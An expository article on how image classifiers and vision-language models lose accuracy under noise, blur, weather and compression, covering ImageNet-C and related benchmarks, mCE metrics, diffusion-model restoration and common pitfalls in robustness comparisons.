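# Corrupted inputs to neural networks: measuring the loss of accuracy and reducing it with a generative model of the data

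## What corrupted inputs and generative models are

Engineers usually train and test image classifiers on clean photographs, and the accuracy they report holds only for clean photographs. Noise, blur, fog or heavy compression can lower accuracy a great deal. *Back to the Source*, by Gao, Zhang and colleagues, reports the drop for ResNet-50, a common 50-layer network. ResNet-50 correctly labels 76.6% of the test photographs in ImageNet, a collection sorted into 1,000 categories. It correctly labels 18.7% on the strongest corruptions of ImageNet-C, a benchmark that applies synthetic noise, blur, weather and digital damage to the same photographs. The network loses roughly three quarters of its correct answers, though it still does far better than random guessing, which would score about 0.1%.

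Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, point out that snow, blur and pixelation do not confuse people the way they confuse neural networks. This suggests that the information needed for the right answer is often still in the picture. A generative model, a second network that learns from clean data alone what clean data look like, may help extract that information.

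### Classifiers, corruptions and accuracy

A classifier is a function f that takes an input x (for an image, the list of its pixel values) and returns one label from a fixed list. *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (2025) uses the usual formal set-up, which assumes a true labelling function that gives every possible input its correct label y. Nobody knows this function, so f is trained on a finite number of examples of it, with the aim of reproducing it on other inputs.

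A corruption is a random map from x to x̃ that leaves the correct label unchanged and that no attacker has chosen. The same photograph can therefore become many different corrupted ones, each with some probability κ(x̃ | x). Sensor noise in poor light, for example, takes a new random value at every pixel. Hendrycks and Dietterich's synthetic fog also varies, with a different cloud for each image. Other corruptions include motion blur from a fast-moving camera, impulse noise from bit errors, and frost from ice crystals on the lens.

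The condition about the label limits which changes count as corruption. Levene and Harris (2026), in *Robustness of neural networks to random noise perturbations of their inputs*, ran noise tests on medical records as well as images, and they added noise only to the numeric entries. They left categorical entries such as gender alone, because changing one would describe a different patient. For images, the condition is partly a convention. If fog completely hides a dog, "dog" is still the correct answer in the benchmark, because that was the label of the clean image. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore be impossible to recover.

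Clean accuracy is the share of uncorrupted test inputs that f classifies correctly:

clean accuracy = P( f(x) = y )

Corrupted accuracy is the same share after corruption, averaged over a set of corruptions c:

corrupted accuracy = average over c of P( f(c(x)) = y )

Hendrycks and Dietterich's benchmark gives its 15 corruption types equal weight, though they would ideally weight each type by how often it occurs in the real world. Equal weights hardly match the conditions of any actual camera, so accuracy on corrupted inputs means little without knowing the corruption types and their severities. The 18.7% above is the accuracy across all 15 types at the highest of five severities, and it would be higher at lower severities.

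### Problems that resemble corruption

An adversarial perturbation also changes the input and keeps the label, but somebody has searched for it. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) introduced the term "adversarial examples" for test images with an imperceptible, non-random change that alters a network's prediction. In the illustration that *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) uses, a network recognises a picture of a panda and then gives a wrong answer for a second picture that looks identical to the human eye. Fog forms without regard to any network, whereas an attacker looks for the one small change δ on which a network fails. Corrupted accuracy is accordingly an average, and adversarial accuracy is a worst case:

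adversarial accuracy = P( f(x+δ) = y for every δ smaller than a budget b )

Adversarial inputs and ordinary corruptions are somewhat related problems. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that one adversarial defence, which attackers had already bypassed, still made predictions noticeably more stable under ordinary small disturbances. Adversarial defences are therefore worth testing on corruptions, but this result gives little reason to assume that they work there.

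Wrong training labels are also called corruption, but they are a different problem from corrupted inputs. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) uses the word for a training set in which the inputs have their usual distribution and only the labels are wrong. *Subtract the Corruption* (2025) describes any damage by a law κ(x′, y′ | x, y), which turns a clean pair of input and label into a damaged pair. Under symmetric label noise, x′ equals x, and y′ is one of the other classes, picked at random. An input corruption, in the sense used here, changes the input but keeps the label, so y′ equals y. Data poisoning can change both, for instance when an attacker stamps a small trigger on training pictures and relabels them all as one target class.

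Inputs can also come from classes that were not in the classifier's training data. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) separates semantic shift, in which new categories appear, from covariate shift, in which the categories stay the same but other features of the images change. A bicycle is a semantic shift for a classifier with no bicycle category, while corrupted images and night photographs of familiar objects are covariate shifts. A classifier trained to recognize dogs should still label a blurred dog correctly, but it should make no prediction for an input from a new class, according to *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021). A detector that measures only how unusual an input is may well flag both kinds of input without distinguishing them.

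### What a generative model learns

The clean training images are samples from an unknown distribution p_data. A generative model is a network that learns an approximation p to this distribution. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives two uses for such an approximation: drawing new samples from it, and computing how probable a given input is under it, which is called scoring below. Many models can do only one of the two, or do one of them badly.

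The standard training method is maximum likelihood, which adjusts the network to make the average of log p(x) over the training images as high as possible. This is difficult because the probabilities of all possible inputs must add up to one. A colour image of only 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 colour values with 256 levels each, so there are 256 to the power 3,072 possible images, too many to sum over. The families of generative model differ mainly in how they avoid this sum.

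An autoencoder uses one network to compress an image to a short code and another to rebuild the image from the code, and training minimises the difference between the two images. The reconstructions are good, but a code picked at random usually decodes to something meaningless, so a plain autoencoder is not useful for generating new images. It also does not estimate p(x), so it cannot score how likely an image is. The variational autoencoder pulls the codes towards a simple known distribution during training, so one can generate an image by drawing a code from that distribution and decoding it. Its training objective is a lower bound on log p(x), which serves as an approximate score. Its samples tend to be blurry because the decoder averages over all the images that share a code.

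Generative adversarial networks train a generator, which turns random noise into images, against a second network trained to distinguish these images from real ones. The generator samples in a single pass but gives no score. Autoregressive models predict a probability distribution for each pixel value from the values before it, and multiply the probabilities of the actual values together. Each distribution sums to one by construction, so the score is exact, but sampling is slow because the values are generated one at a time. Normalizing flows transform simple noise into data through an invertible function. They sample and score exactly, but every layer has to be invertible, which restricts the network's design.

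Energy-based models give each input a number E(x), low for realistic inputs, and set p(x) proportional to exp(−E(x)). The constant of proportionality stays unknown. One can therefore say which of two inputs is more probable under the model but not how probable either of them is, and sampling takes a long chain of small random steps. Bond-Taylor, Leach and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Generative Modelling*, describe a variant that needs no separate network. If f_y(x) is the raw output of an ordinary classifier for class y, then

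E(x) = −ln Σ_y exp( f_y(x) )

defines an energy, and one can train the same network to classify and to model the data.

Diffusion models, the last family, are very good at sampling but only moderately good at scoring. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020) reports both on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 photographs. The diffusion model's samples were better than those of most models of the time. Its score, a bound on the number of bits needed to encode each colour value, was 3.75, against 2.80 for a strong autoregressive model (lower is better). The paper also found that more than half of the diffusion model's bits describe detail that people cannot see, which matters when the score is used to judge whether a picture looks normal.

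### The diffusion model step by step

A diffusion model learns to remove Gaussian noise, that is, random numbers from a bell curve added independently to every pixel value. The forward process starts from a clean image x_0 and adds noise in T small steps. Step t shrinks the image slightly and adds noise with variance β_t. Write α_t for 1−β_t and ᾱ_t for the product of α_1 to α_t. All the steps up to t then collapse into one:

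x_t = √ᾱ_t · x_0 + √(1−ᾱ_t) · ε

where ε is Gaussian noise with variance 1. One can jump straight to any noise level without computing the levels in between.

Ho and colleagues use T = 1,000, increase β_t linearly from 0.0001 to 0.02, and rescale pixel values from the range 0 to 255 to the range −1 to 1. At t = 150, ᾱ_t ≈ 0.788, so x_150 = 0.888 · x_0 + 0.460 · ε. A pixel of brightness 200 has the value 0.569 on the new scale. If its noise draw is −1, its noisy value is 0.888 × 0.569 − 0.460 ≈ 0.045, or brightness 133. The weight on the clean image falls to 0.28 by t = 500 and to 0.006 by t = 1,000, when almost only noise is left.

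Training teaches a network ε_θ to predict the noise from the noisy image and the step number. Each round takes a clean image, picks t at random between 1 and T, draws ε, builds x_t by the formula above and reduces the squared error

L = ‖ ε − ε_θ(x_t, t) ‖²

Training requires no labels. The strict likelihood bound weights the steps unequally. Ho and colleagues dropped the weights and got much better samples with a slightly worse likelihood, which is one reason the samples from these models are better than their likelihoods suggest.

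An estimate of the clean image comes from solving the forward equation for x_0, with the predicted noise in place of the true one:

x̂_0 = ( x_t − √(1−ᾱ_t) · ε_θ(x_t, t) ) / √ᾱ_t

If the network predicts −0.9 for the pixel above instead of the true −1, the estimated brightness is 193 instead of 200. The same error at t = 500 would change the estimate by about 44 levels, because dividing by √ᾱ_t magnifies it. A network trained on squared error also learns to predict an average, so x̂_0 approximates the average of all the clean images that could have led to x_t. These images are nearly the same at low noise, but at high noise there are many different ones, so their average is blurry.

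To get a sharp image the model goes back one step at a time:

x_{t−1} = (1/√α_t) · ( x_t − (β_t / √(1−ᾱ_t)) · ε_θ(x_t, t) ) + σ_t · z

Here z is fresh Gaussian noise (zero in the last step) and σ_t is a fixed constant; σ_t² = β_t is one choice that works. *Tackling the Generative Learning Trilemma with Denoising Diffusion GANs* (2021) describes an equivalent procedure that is easier to remember, in which each step estimates the clean image and then draws x_{t−1} from the distribution it would have if that estimate were true. The mean of this distribution mixes x̂_0 and x_t, with weights of about 0.013 and 0.987 at t = 150. Each step changes the image slightly, and generating one picture from pure noise takes 1,000 runs of the network.

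The reverse process can start from a partly noised image instead of pure noise. Ho and colleagues fixed x_t at various noise levels and ran the process several times from each. The results kept everything but fine detail when t was small, and only the large-scale features when t was large. Adding more noise to a corrupted photograph therefore removes more of the damage but also more of the object.

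Lai and colleagues call the forward process a "corruption process". The term can mislead, because the process is a deliberate part of training and damages the data only with Gaussian noise. A foggy photograph x̃ is not an x_t for any t, so the formulas are not guaranteed to hold for it.

### Four uses against corruption

A generative model of clean images can restore the input by replacing x̃ with an estimate of the clean image, which the unchanged classifier then labels. The model captures which clean images are plausible, and Bayes' rule combines this with any knowledge of the corruption. The model can also generate training data so that the classifier learns from more varied images. This requires the model to produce good samples, but not to score inputs. A model that scores inputs separately for each class can replace the classifier by picking the class under which x̃ is most probable.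 Finally, a model can detect suspect inputs by their unusually low scores, so that they can be rejected or checked by a person. Detection may prevent a wrong label from being used, but it does not restore lost accuracy.

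## Measuring the loss of accuracy

To measure the loss, researchers fix the classifier, choose corruptions absent from its training data, apply each one at several severities, record the error for each corruption separately, and average the errors at the end. Researchers who choose the corruptions after seeing the results, or who adjust the classifier between tests, will probably report too small a loss.

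Classifiers that use test-time adaptation cannot stay fixed, because they adjust themselves to unlabelled inputs as these arrive. When Nam, Kim and colleagues (2025) ran one such method on images with Gaussian noise in *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation*, the mismatch between the classifier's confidence and its accuracy roughly tripled from the start of the run to the end. For these systems, one has to keep the whole procedure the same instead, including the order of the corruptions and whether the classifier is reset for each.

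### ImageNet-C and its smaller versions

Hendrycks and Dietterich built ImageNet-C from the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. They ran every image through 15 corruption algorithms at five severities, which gives 75 altered copies of each photograph and 3.75 million test images in all. The algorithms fall into four groups:

- Noise: Gaussian noise, shot noise (from the discrete nature of light) and impulse noise (scattered pixels of the wrong colour).
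- Blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion, and zoom, which occurs when the camera moves quickly towards the object.
- Weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness.
- Digital: contrast, pixelation, JPEG compression, and elastic transformation, which stretches or squeezes small regions.

The damage can be negligible at severity 1 and can destroy most of the picture at severity 5. Severity levels only rank the strengths of a single corruption, so images with severity 3 fog and severity 3 brightness need not be equally hard to classify. AlexNet, an early image network, has an average error rate of 56.5% over the five severities of brightness and 92.3% over those of impulse noise.

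Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the 15 test corruptions and ask researchers who do so to disclose it, but they allow training on any other images and distortions. They also supply four extra corruptions for choosing a method's settings: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter (rain or mud on the lens) and saturation.

CIFAR-10-C applies the same 15 corruption types and five severities to the test images of CIFAR-10, and CIFAR-100-C does the same for CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. Both take much less compute to run than ImageNet-C. However, their 32 × 32 images have little fine detail to lose, so the results may not carry over to full-sized photographs.

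### Corruption error, mCE and relative mCE

Let E_{s,c} be the share of images that a classifier gets wrong under corruption c at severity s. A plain average of these errors would mix easy and hard corruptions. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide by the errors of a reference network, for which they use AlexNet:

CE_c = Σ_s E_{s,c} / Σ_s E^ref_{s,c}

The sums run over the five severities. The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of CE_c over the 15 corruptions. Relative corruption error compares the increases in error instead, so it first subtracts each network's error on clean images:

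relative CE_c = Σ_s ( E_{s,c} − E_clean ) / Σ_s ( E^ref_{s,c} − E^ref_clean )

The relative mCE is again the average over the corruptions.

Suppose that classifier A has errors of 30, 40, 50, 65 and 75% at the five severities of one corruption, and that the reference has 60, 70, 80, 90 and 95%. The sums are 260 and 395, so the corruption error is 260/395, or 65.8%. If the clean errors are 24% for A and 43.5% for the reference, the increases add up to 260 − 120 = 140 and 395 − 217.5 = 177.5. The relative corruption error is 140/177.5, or 78.9%. Now take a classifier B that is poor on clean images but loses little under corruption:

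| | Clean error | Average corrupted error | Corruption error | Relative corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 43.5% | 79% | 100% | 100% |
| A | 24% | 52% | 65.8% | 78.9% |
| B | 40% | 55% | 69.6% | 42.3% |

A makes fewer mistakes on corrupted images, so it has the better corruption error. B has the better relative corruption error because its error rises by only 15 points, against 28 for A. Real networks can also rank differently on the two measures. ResNet-50 has a lower mCE than the smaller ResNet-18 (76.7% against 84.7%) but a slightly higher relative mCE (105.0% against 103.9%). Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that the progress from AlexNet to ResNet on corrupted images came mostly from better accuracy in general.

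For somebody choosing a classifier, mCE is usually more useful than relative mCE because it measures how many mistakes the classifier makes. Relative mCE can also improve when a classifier gets worse. If a restoration step raised A's clean error from 24% to 30% and left its corrupted errors unchanged, A's relative corruption error would fall from 78.9% to 62.0%. Relative mCE should therefore always be reported with the clean accuracy.

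Both measures are relative to AlexNet, so neither is an error rate. ResNet-50's mCE of 76.7%, for example, corresponds to an average error of about 61%, calculated from the published values. Dividing by AlexNet's results also weights the corruptions unequally. One extra percentage point of error on brightness raises mCE 1.6 times as much as one on impulse noise, because AlexNet makes fewer errors on brightness. For relative mCE, the factor is almost four. It is sensible to report the plain average error alongside mCE, as *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) does.

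### Dissimilar, depth-based and continuous corruptions

A classifier's training images can resemble a corruption even when its developers left that corruption out of training. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, trained several CIFAR-10 classifiers on altered images, none of them with motion blur, and tested them all on motion blur. Geometric alterations such as shifts helped considerably, while colour changes did not help. The training method overlaid several altered copies of the same picture, and slightly shifted copies look much like a blur when overlaid.

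Mintun and colleagues built ImageNet-C̄ ("C-bar") to test methods on less familiar corruptions. They wrote 30 new ones and compared them with those of ImageNet-C by their average effect on a network's last hidden layer:

F(c) = average over x of [ h(c(x)) − h(x) ]

Here h(x) is the list of values in that layer, and two corruptions count as similar if their F values are close. The benchmark consists of the ten types that differed most from ImageNet-C, including sparkles, concentric waves and a checkerboard that hides parts of the picture. Mintun and colleagues set the severities so that an ordinarily trained network would have about the same average error on both benchmarks. ResNet-50's average error is 58.1% on ImageNet-C and 57.7% on ImageNet-C̄.

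All seven special training methods tested on ImageNet had higher errors on the new corruptions, ImageNet-C̄, than on ImageNet-C. Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches of the training images, lowered the error by 8.8 points on ImageNet-C but by only 1.1 points on ImageNet-C̄. AugMix, which blends several altered copies of each image, lowered it by 8.9 and 5.3 points, so the two methods would look equally good if tested only on ImageNet-C. But ten corruptions are a small sample. Without the checkerboard and one type of noise, Patch Gaussian's gain on ImageNet-C̄ would shrink to 0.2 points.

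Another weakness of ImageNet-C is that it ignores distance. A real lens blurs objects according to how far they are from the plane of focus, and fog hides a distant car more than a near one. Kar, Yeo and colleagues (2022), in *3D Common Corruptions and Data Augmentation*, describe 20 corruptions, most of which use the geometry of the scene, and apply some of them to ImageNet to make ImageNet-3DCC. Their fog gives each pixel the colour

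I = R·v + A·(1 − v), with v = exp(−β·d)

where R is the clean colour, A the colour of the fog, d the distance to the object and β the thickness of the fog. With β = 0.1 per metre, 61% of the light from an object 5 metres away reaches the camera, but only 5% of the light from an object 30 metres away.

ImageNet has no depth data, so Kar and colleagues estimated depth with MiDaS, a network that predicts it from a single picture. They checked this on scenes with known depth and found a correlation of 0.79 between a network's errors on images made with predicted depth and its errors on images made with true depth. For corruptions with a counterpart in ImageNet-C, they matched severities by SSIM, a measure of how similar two images are in structure. Mintun and colleagues had matched theirs by classifier error, so equal severity numbers in the two benchmarks do not imply equal difficulty.

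Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025), in *CNS-Bench*, generate their test images with a diffusion model instead of altering photographs. For each pair of class and shift, such as one animal and snow, they train a small set of extra weights Δθ and add it to the model's weights θ with an adjustable factor s:

θ(s) = θ + s·Δθ

Raising s adds snow gradually. The extra weights stay off during the early denoising steps, which largely preserves the layout of the picture. The published set contains 14 weather and style shifts at five severities, but one can generate any strength in between. One can therefore find an image's failure point, the smallest s at which the classifier gives a wrong answer. Dünkel and colleagues tested more than 40 classifiers and found that their ranking can change with the type and strength of the shift.

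A strong shift may turn the object in a generated test image into something else, in which case the "wrong" answer could be right. The automatic filter in CNS-Bench removed 88% of such images from a hand-labelled set, along with 12% of the good ones. The generator can also lower accuracy without any shift. ResNet-50 correctly labelled 68% of the images from a standard diffusion model, and 74% after Dünkel and colleagues fitted the diffusion model to ImageNet's classes. The fair baseline is therefore accuracy on generated images at s = 0. A remedy based on a similar diffusion model might also have an advantage on these images that it would not have on photographs.

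A method can reduce error on one benchmark but not on another. *Suppress and Diversify* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a training step that favours the internal features that corruption disturbs least. Adding it to AugMix lowered mCE from 72.8% to 68.1% on ImageNet-C and from 70.3% to 68.3% on ImageNet-3DCC, but raised it from 74.8% to 75.4% on ImageNet-C̄. The rise is small and may be due to chance, but the ImageNet-C result alone would have led one to expect a clear improvement.

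### Common faults in comparisons

Some papers report accuracy at severity 5 and others the average over all five severities. Gao and colleagues report 18.7% accuracy for ResNet-50 at severity 5, while Mintun and colleagues measured an error of 58.1% over all severities, which is an accuracy of 41.9%. A new method with 30% accuracy at severity 5 would be a large improvement on 18.7%, but it would appear to reduce accuracy if it were compared with 41.9%.

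Restoring a picture with a diffusion model can take many runs of a large network, so researchers may test on only a subset of the images. If the true accuracy is a and the subset has n images, the standard error of the measured accuracy is √( a(1−a)/n ). At an accuracy of 40%, a random subset of 1,000 images gives a 95% margin of about ±3 percentage points, and the full 50,000 give about ±0.4. Many claimed improvements are smaller than 3 points. Applying all 15 corruptions to the same 1,000 images reduces the error less than testing 15,000 different images would, because a photograph that is hard under one corruption is often hard under others. When two methods are compared, running both on the same images gives a more precise estimate of the difference between them.

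Using fewer classes also changes the task. In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) measured a ResNet-50 error of 7.9% on clean ImageNet images from 200 classes, compared with roughly 24% for all 1,000. They chose the 200 classes partly to avoid easily confused pairs, such as Norwich and Norfolk terriers.

Training on the test corruptions, even in a small share of the images, makes the results nearly useless as evidence about new corruptions. Mintun and colleagues trained classifiers on mixtures of impulse noise and motion blur, and the error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images contained it. With generative remedies, it is harder to decide which corruptions count as new. A diffusion model is trained on images with Gaussian noise, so good results on the noise corruptions are weak evidence of how well it handles fog or blur.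 It is best to report results for the four groups of corruptions separately.

A subtler mistake is to tune a method's settings, such as how much noise to add before denoising, on the test corruptions. The four extra corruptions are meant to prevent this. Mintun and colleagues argue that the four resemble the test corruptions too closely to show how a method handles unfamiliar damage, and they recommend tuning on corruptions unlike those used for testing. Researchers also sometimes include the extra four in the final score. *Combined Image Data Augmentations diminish the benefits of Adaptive Label Smoothing* (Siedel, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) averages accuracy over 19 corruptions, apparently the 15 plus the four, so its result is not comparable with a 15-corruption average.

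Finally, the handling of image files can alter the corruption. The ImageNet-C files are lightly compressed JPEGs, so an image with Gaussian noise also has slight compression damage. Mintun and colleagues applied the corruptions in memory, and they warn that this choice can affect results, especially for corruptions with fine detail. Resizing can matter even more. Averaging each two-by-two block of pixels into one halves the standard deviation of independent pixel noise, so a restoration method that resizes its input may seem to remove noise that the resizing removed. One can check for this by measuring accuracy on corrupted images that have been resized and saved in the same way but not restored.

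### Whether synthetic corruptions predict real ones

Gains on synthetic corruptions are of limited value if they don't carry over to real ones. In 2020, Taori and colleagues questioned whether they do. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, Taori's group used ImageNetV2, a newly collected imitation of the ImageNet validation set, and concluded that methods such as training on altered images do not significantly improve robustness to natural changes in the data.

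Hendrycks and colleagues replied by collecting 1,000 real blurry photographs from 100 ImageNet classes, searching Flickr for class names together with the word "blurry". Methods that helped with synthetic blur also helped with real blur. This is direct evidence against the claim that results on synthetic corruptions never carry over to real ones, but it covers only one family of corruptions. The photographs also have no clean versions, so one cannot measure how much the blur itself reduced accuracy.

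The two findings are compatible. ImageNetV2 tests classifiers on a new collection of photographs, and there is no obvious reason why training against noise or blur should help with that. Hendrycks and colleagues found that error rates roughly doubled when a classifier of North American shopfronts had to label French ones, and that such training hardly helped. Mintun and colleagues suggest that gains on synthetic corruptions carry over to real ones when the network represents the two similarly, and probably do not otherwise. Their experiments support this for pairs of synthetic corruptions, but they did not test real ones.

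If this is right, better simulation should help. Kar and colleagues compared their depth-based focus blur with 200 images from Adobe After Effects, a commercial program for realistic effects. They tested a network that estimates the orientation of surfaces, and its errors on the two versions had a correlation of 0.80. The correlation was clearly lower for the uniform blur of ImageNet-C. But After Effects is also a simulation, and a classifier might behave differently from a network that estimates surface orientation.

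In *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*, Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) argue for sorting corruptions by physical cause as well as appearance. They distinguish four sources: the environment, the sensor and optics, the image processing, and faults in transmission or hardware. Blur, for example, can come from a badly focused lens, movement during the exposure or smoothing software. Lens blur varies with distance, whereas software often smooths the whole picture evenly, so a system that handles one kind of blur may fail on another. They also show that "Gaussian blur" at the same severity number can be visibly stronger in one program than in another. They recommend measuring the difference between the clean and corrupted images, but do not claim that this difference predicts how hard an image is to classify.

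This makes the objection more precise, because we can ask whether a benchmark includes the causes of corruption that a particular camera will encounter. It does not answer the objection, because Becker and colleagues also built their test set by applying algorithms to clean photographs. Some direct evidence from real photographs supports the gains measured on synthetic blur, but for noise, weather and compression, the case for ImageNet-C rests mostly on how closely its synthetic corruptions resemble real ones. Anyone interested in a particular camera should also test on degraded pictures from that camera.

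## How much accuracy networks lose, and why

Newer image classifiers lose much less accuracy to corruption than older ones. Gao and colleagues tested five classifiers on ImageNet-C at severity 5, without any remedy. Swin cuts the image into small patches and relates them to one another, while ConvNeXt modernises the convolutional design behind ResNet-50. T and B stand for the smaller and larger versions.

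| Network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at severity 5 | Corrupted as a share of clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.6% | 18.7% | 24% |
| Swin-T | 81.2% | 33.1% | 41% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 82.1% | 39.3% | 48% |
| Swin-B | 83.4% | 40.5% | 49% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 83.9% | 45.6% | 54% |

From ResNet-50 to ConvNeXt-B, accuracy rises by 7.3 points on clean inputs and by 26.9 points on corrupted ones. Better general accuracy therefore probably does not fully explain the gain on corrupted inputs, although it nearly did from AlexNet to ResNet.

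Some of the improvement comes from training rather than architecture. Yang and colleagues report an mCE of 76.7% for the original ResNet-50. With modern training recipes, the same architecture reaches 66.5% and ConvNeXt-B reaches 53.6%. The recipe alone accounts for about 10 of the 23 points between the first figure and the last. However, modern recipes alter the training images more strongly, and some of these alterations may resemble the test corruptions.

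### Differences between corruptions

The average hides very large differences. In *SteeringTTA*, a paper on restoring images with a diffusion model, Yu, Oh and colleagues (2025) give ResNet-50's accuracy without restoration for each corruption at severity 5:

| Group | Accuracy by corruption | Group average |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian 5.2%, impulse 6.0%, shot 8.2% | 6.5% |
| Blur | glass 5.8%, defocus 12.0%, motion 12.8%, zoom 21.2% | 13.0% |
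| Digital | contrast 3.0%, elastic 14.6%, pixelation 30.4%, JPEG 43.2% | 22.8% |
| Weather | snow 16.8%, frost 20.8%, fog 21.4%, brightness 54.8% | 28.5% |

These figures come from only 500 photographs, so the margin of error is about ±2 points for the lowest values and ±4 for brightness. Both margins are small compared with the differences in the table. ResNet-50 correctly classifies 18 times as many pictures under changed brightness as under reduced contrast. The overall average of 18.4% is close to Gao and colleagues' 18.7%.

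### Large pretrained models

The largest image models do better still, although their published scores come from different test protocols. *DINOv3* (2025) presents a 7-billion-parameter network trained on images without labels and compares it with other large networks. The paper freezes each network, trains one linear layer on clean ImageNet photographs to predict the class from the network's output, and tests the result on ImageNet-C. The score measures error, so lower is better. DINOv3 scores 19.6, its predecessor DINOv2 24.1, and three networks trained on pictures with captions score 22.7 (PEcore), 30.0 (SigLIP 2) and 33.0 (EVA-CLIP). These scores can't be converted into accuracy at severity 5, so they aren't comparable with the 45.6% for ConvNeXt-B.

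All five networks have a clean accuracy between 87.3% and 89.3%, but the worst ImageNet-C score is 1.7 times the best. Clean accuracy in this range is a poor predictor of accuracy on corrupted images. A large network doesn't necessarily score well either, since EVA-CLIP has 18 billion parameters and the worst score of the five.

Across a wider range of models, size does seem to help. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 models on six kinds of altered image, one of which was ImageNet-C. They measured the share of originally correct answers that became wrong, averaged over the six kinds, and fitted

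share lost (%) = 137.67 − 0.46 · log₁₀(training images) − 12.53 · log₁₀(parameters)

According to this fit, ten times as many parameters reduce the loss of accuracy by 12.5 points, and ten times as many training images reduce it by only half a point. But the models also differ in design, age and training method, so we can't use the fit to predict the effect of enlarging one of them. The quality of the data probably matters more than the small coefficient suggests. DINOv2, trained on 142 million selected images, did slightly better than SigLIP models trained on about 155 times as many.

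A model trained on huge amounts of web data can still lose much of its accuracy when its inputs are corrupted. CLIP, for example, learns to match pictures with their captions. It can then classify pictures without further training by comparing a picture's embedding (the list of numbers the network uses to represent it) with the embeddings of phrases such as "a photo of a dog". *BATCLIP* (2024) reports average accuracy as low as 24.5% when CLIP classifies ImageNet-C pictures this way at severity 5. Most corruptions noticeably reduced accuracy even at severity 1.

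Results on general photographs may not carry over to a specialised use. Koddenbrock, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), in *On the Domain Robustness of Contrastive Vision-Language Models*, used a language model to choose plausible corruptions for six uses, including driving, satellite pictures and medical scans. CLIP was the most robust of three models overall, but SigLIP held up better in some of the uses. Besides accuracy they measured how often a corruption changes the model's answer:

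flip probability = P( f(c(x)) ≠ f(x) )

Measuring flip probability needs no labels, so anyone can do it on pictures from their own camera. It should not be the only measure, because a model that gives the same wrong answer every time has a flip probability of zero.

### Vision-language models and visible severity

Vision-language models take a picture and a question and answer in text. They appear to lose less accuracy than classifiers, partly because they can answer some questions without looking at the picture. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?*, tested several such models on conventional corruptions. On six general question sets, the accuracy of Qwen3-VL-8B fell from 74.9% to 63.9%. The accuracy of a version that reasons at length before answering fell from 79.9% to 66.1%, so its lead shrank from 5.0 points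 to 2.2. Across six pairs of a base model and a reasoning version, when both models were right on the clean picture, they were either both right or both wrong on the corrupted one in 91% of cases. Longer reasoning apparently does little to make up for visual evidence the model missed.

*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) is the broadest test of these models. It applies 49 alterations to the inputs of 11 open-weight models with 4 to 30 billion parameters. Forty-two of the alterations have three severities and seven are either on or off, which makes 133 settings. The questions come from MMBench, which depends heavily on the picture, and MMMU-Pro, which requires more specialist reasoning. The main averages cover the nine models that answer without extended reasoning. Larger commercial systems may behave differently.

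On MMBench, severely reducing brightness lowered accuracy by 1.6 points on average, while low-severity glass blur, which looks much milder, lowered it by 8.1 points. The largest drops, of up to 34 points, occurred at high severity and came mostly from resampling and geometric changes, namely upsampling (enlarging a picture by interpolating between its pixels) and elastic distortion. At low severity, no corruption lowered any model's accuracy by more than 10.8 points, and most lowered it by less than one.

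Severity does predict the average loss. Saxena and colleagues express each drop as a share of the benefit of having the picture at all, which they measure by removing it:

relative corruption error = (clean accuracy − corrupted accuracy) / (clean accuracy − accuracy without the picture)

On MMBench, the mean loss of accuracy rose from 1.6% at low severity to 9.7% at high severity. But as on ImageNet-C, severity is a poor guide when comparing different corruptions, because the levels reflect how bad a picture looks to people, who judge the whole scene. Darkening a picture makes it look badly damaged but preserves its edges and the relations between neighbouring pixels. Glass blur shuffles pixels over short distances, which disturbs these local relations but leaves the scene recognisable.

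Saxena and colleagues suggest that the patch design of most vision-language models is to blame. The image encoder turns each small square of the picture into a list of numbers, and shuffling or stretching the contents of a square could produce patterns absent from its training data. They did not test this hypothesis by changing the design. ResNet-50 does not cut images into patches, yet it gets 5.8% right under glass blur and 54.8% under changed brightness, so patches cannot be the only reason. Patches might also help explain why vision-language models often handle strong noise better than resampling, whereas noise is among the worst corruptions for ResNet-50. Koddenbrock and colleagues found that smaller patches sometimes improve robustness, but the effect varies with the kind of image.

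In *VLM-RobustBench*, turning the picture upside down lowered accuracy on MMBench by 10.3 points, inverting its colours by 10.1, and mirroring it by 6.9. The drop for upside-down pictures may mean, as Saxena and colleagues suggest, that the models expect objects to be upright. But mirroring changes the correct answer to a question about which object is on the left, and inversion changes the answer to a question about colour, so such changes are not corruptions in the sense used here.

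Accuracy also sometimes improved as severity increased. Saxena and colleagues attribute this to real model behaviour because they fixed the random numbers behind each corruption, but the choice of questions still involves chance. With 532 questions from MMMU-Pro and an accuracy of about 35%, the margin of error for a single model is ±4 points, so many small reversals on that set could be due to chance. The reversal for glass blur is harder to dismiss, because the average drop over nine models was largest at low severity on both question sets. It may reflect a real weakness in the models, or the low-severity setting may be less mild for a network than its parameters suggest.

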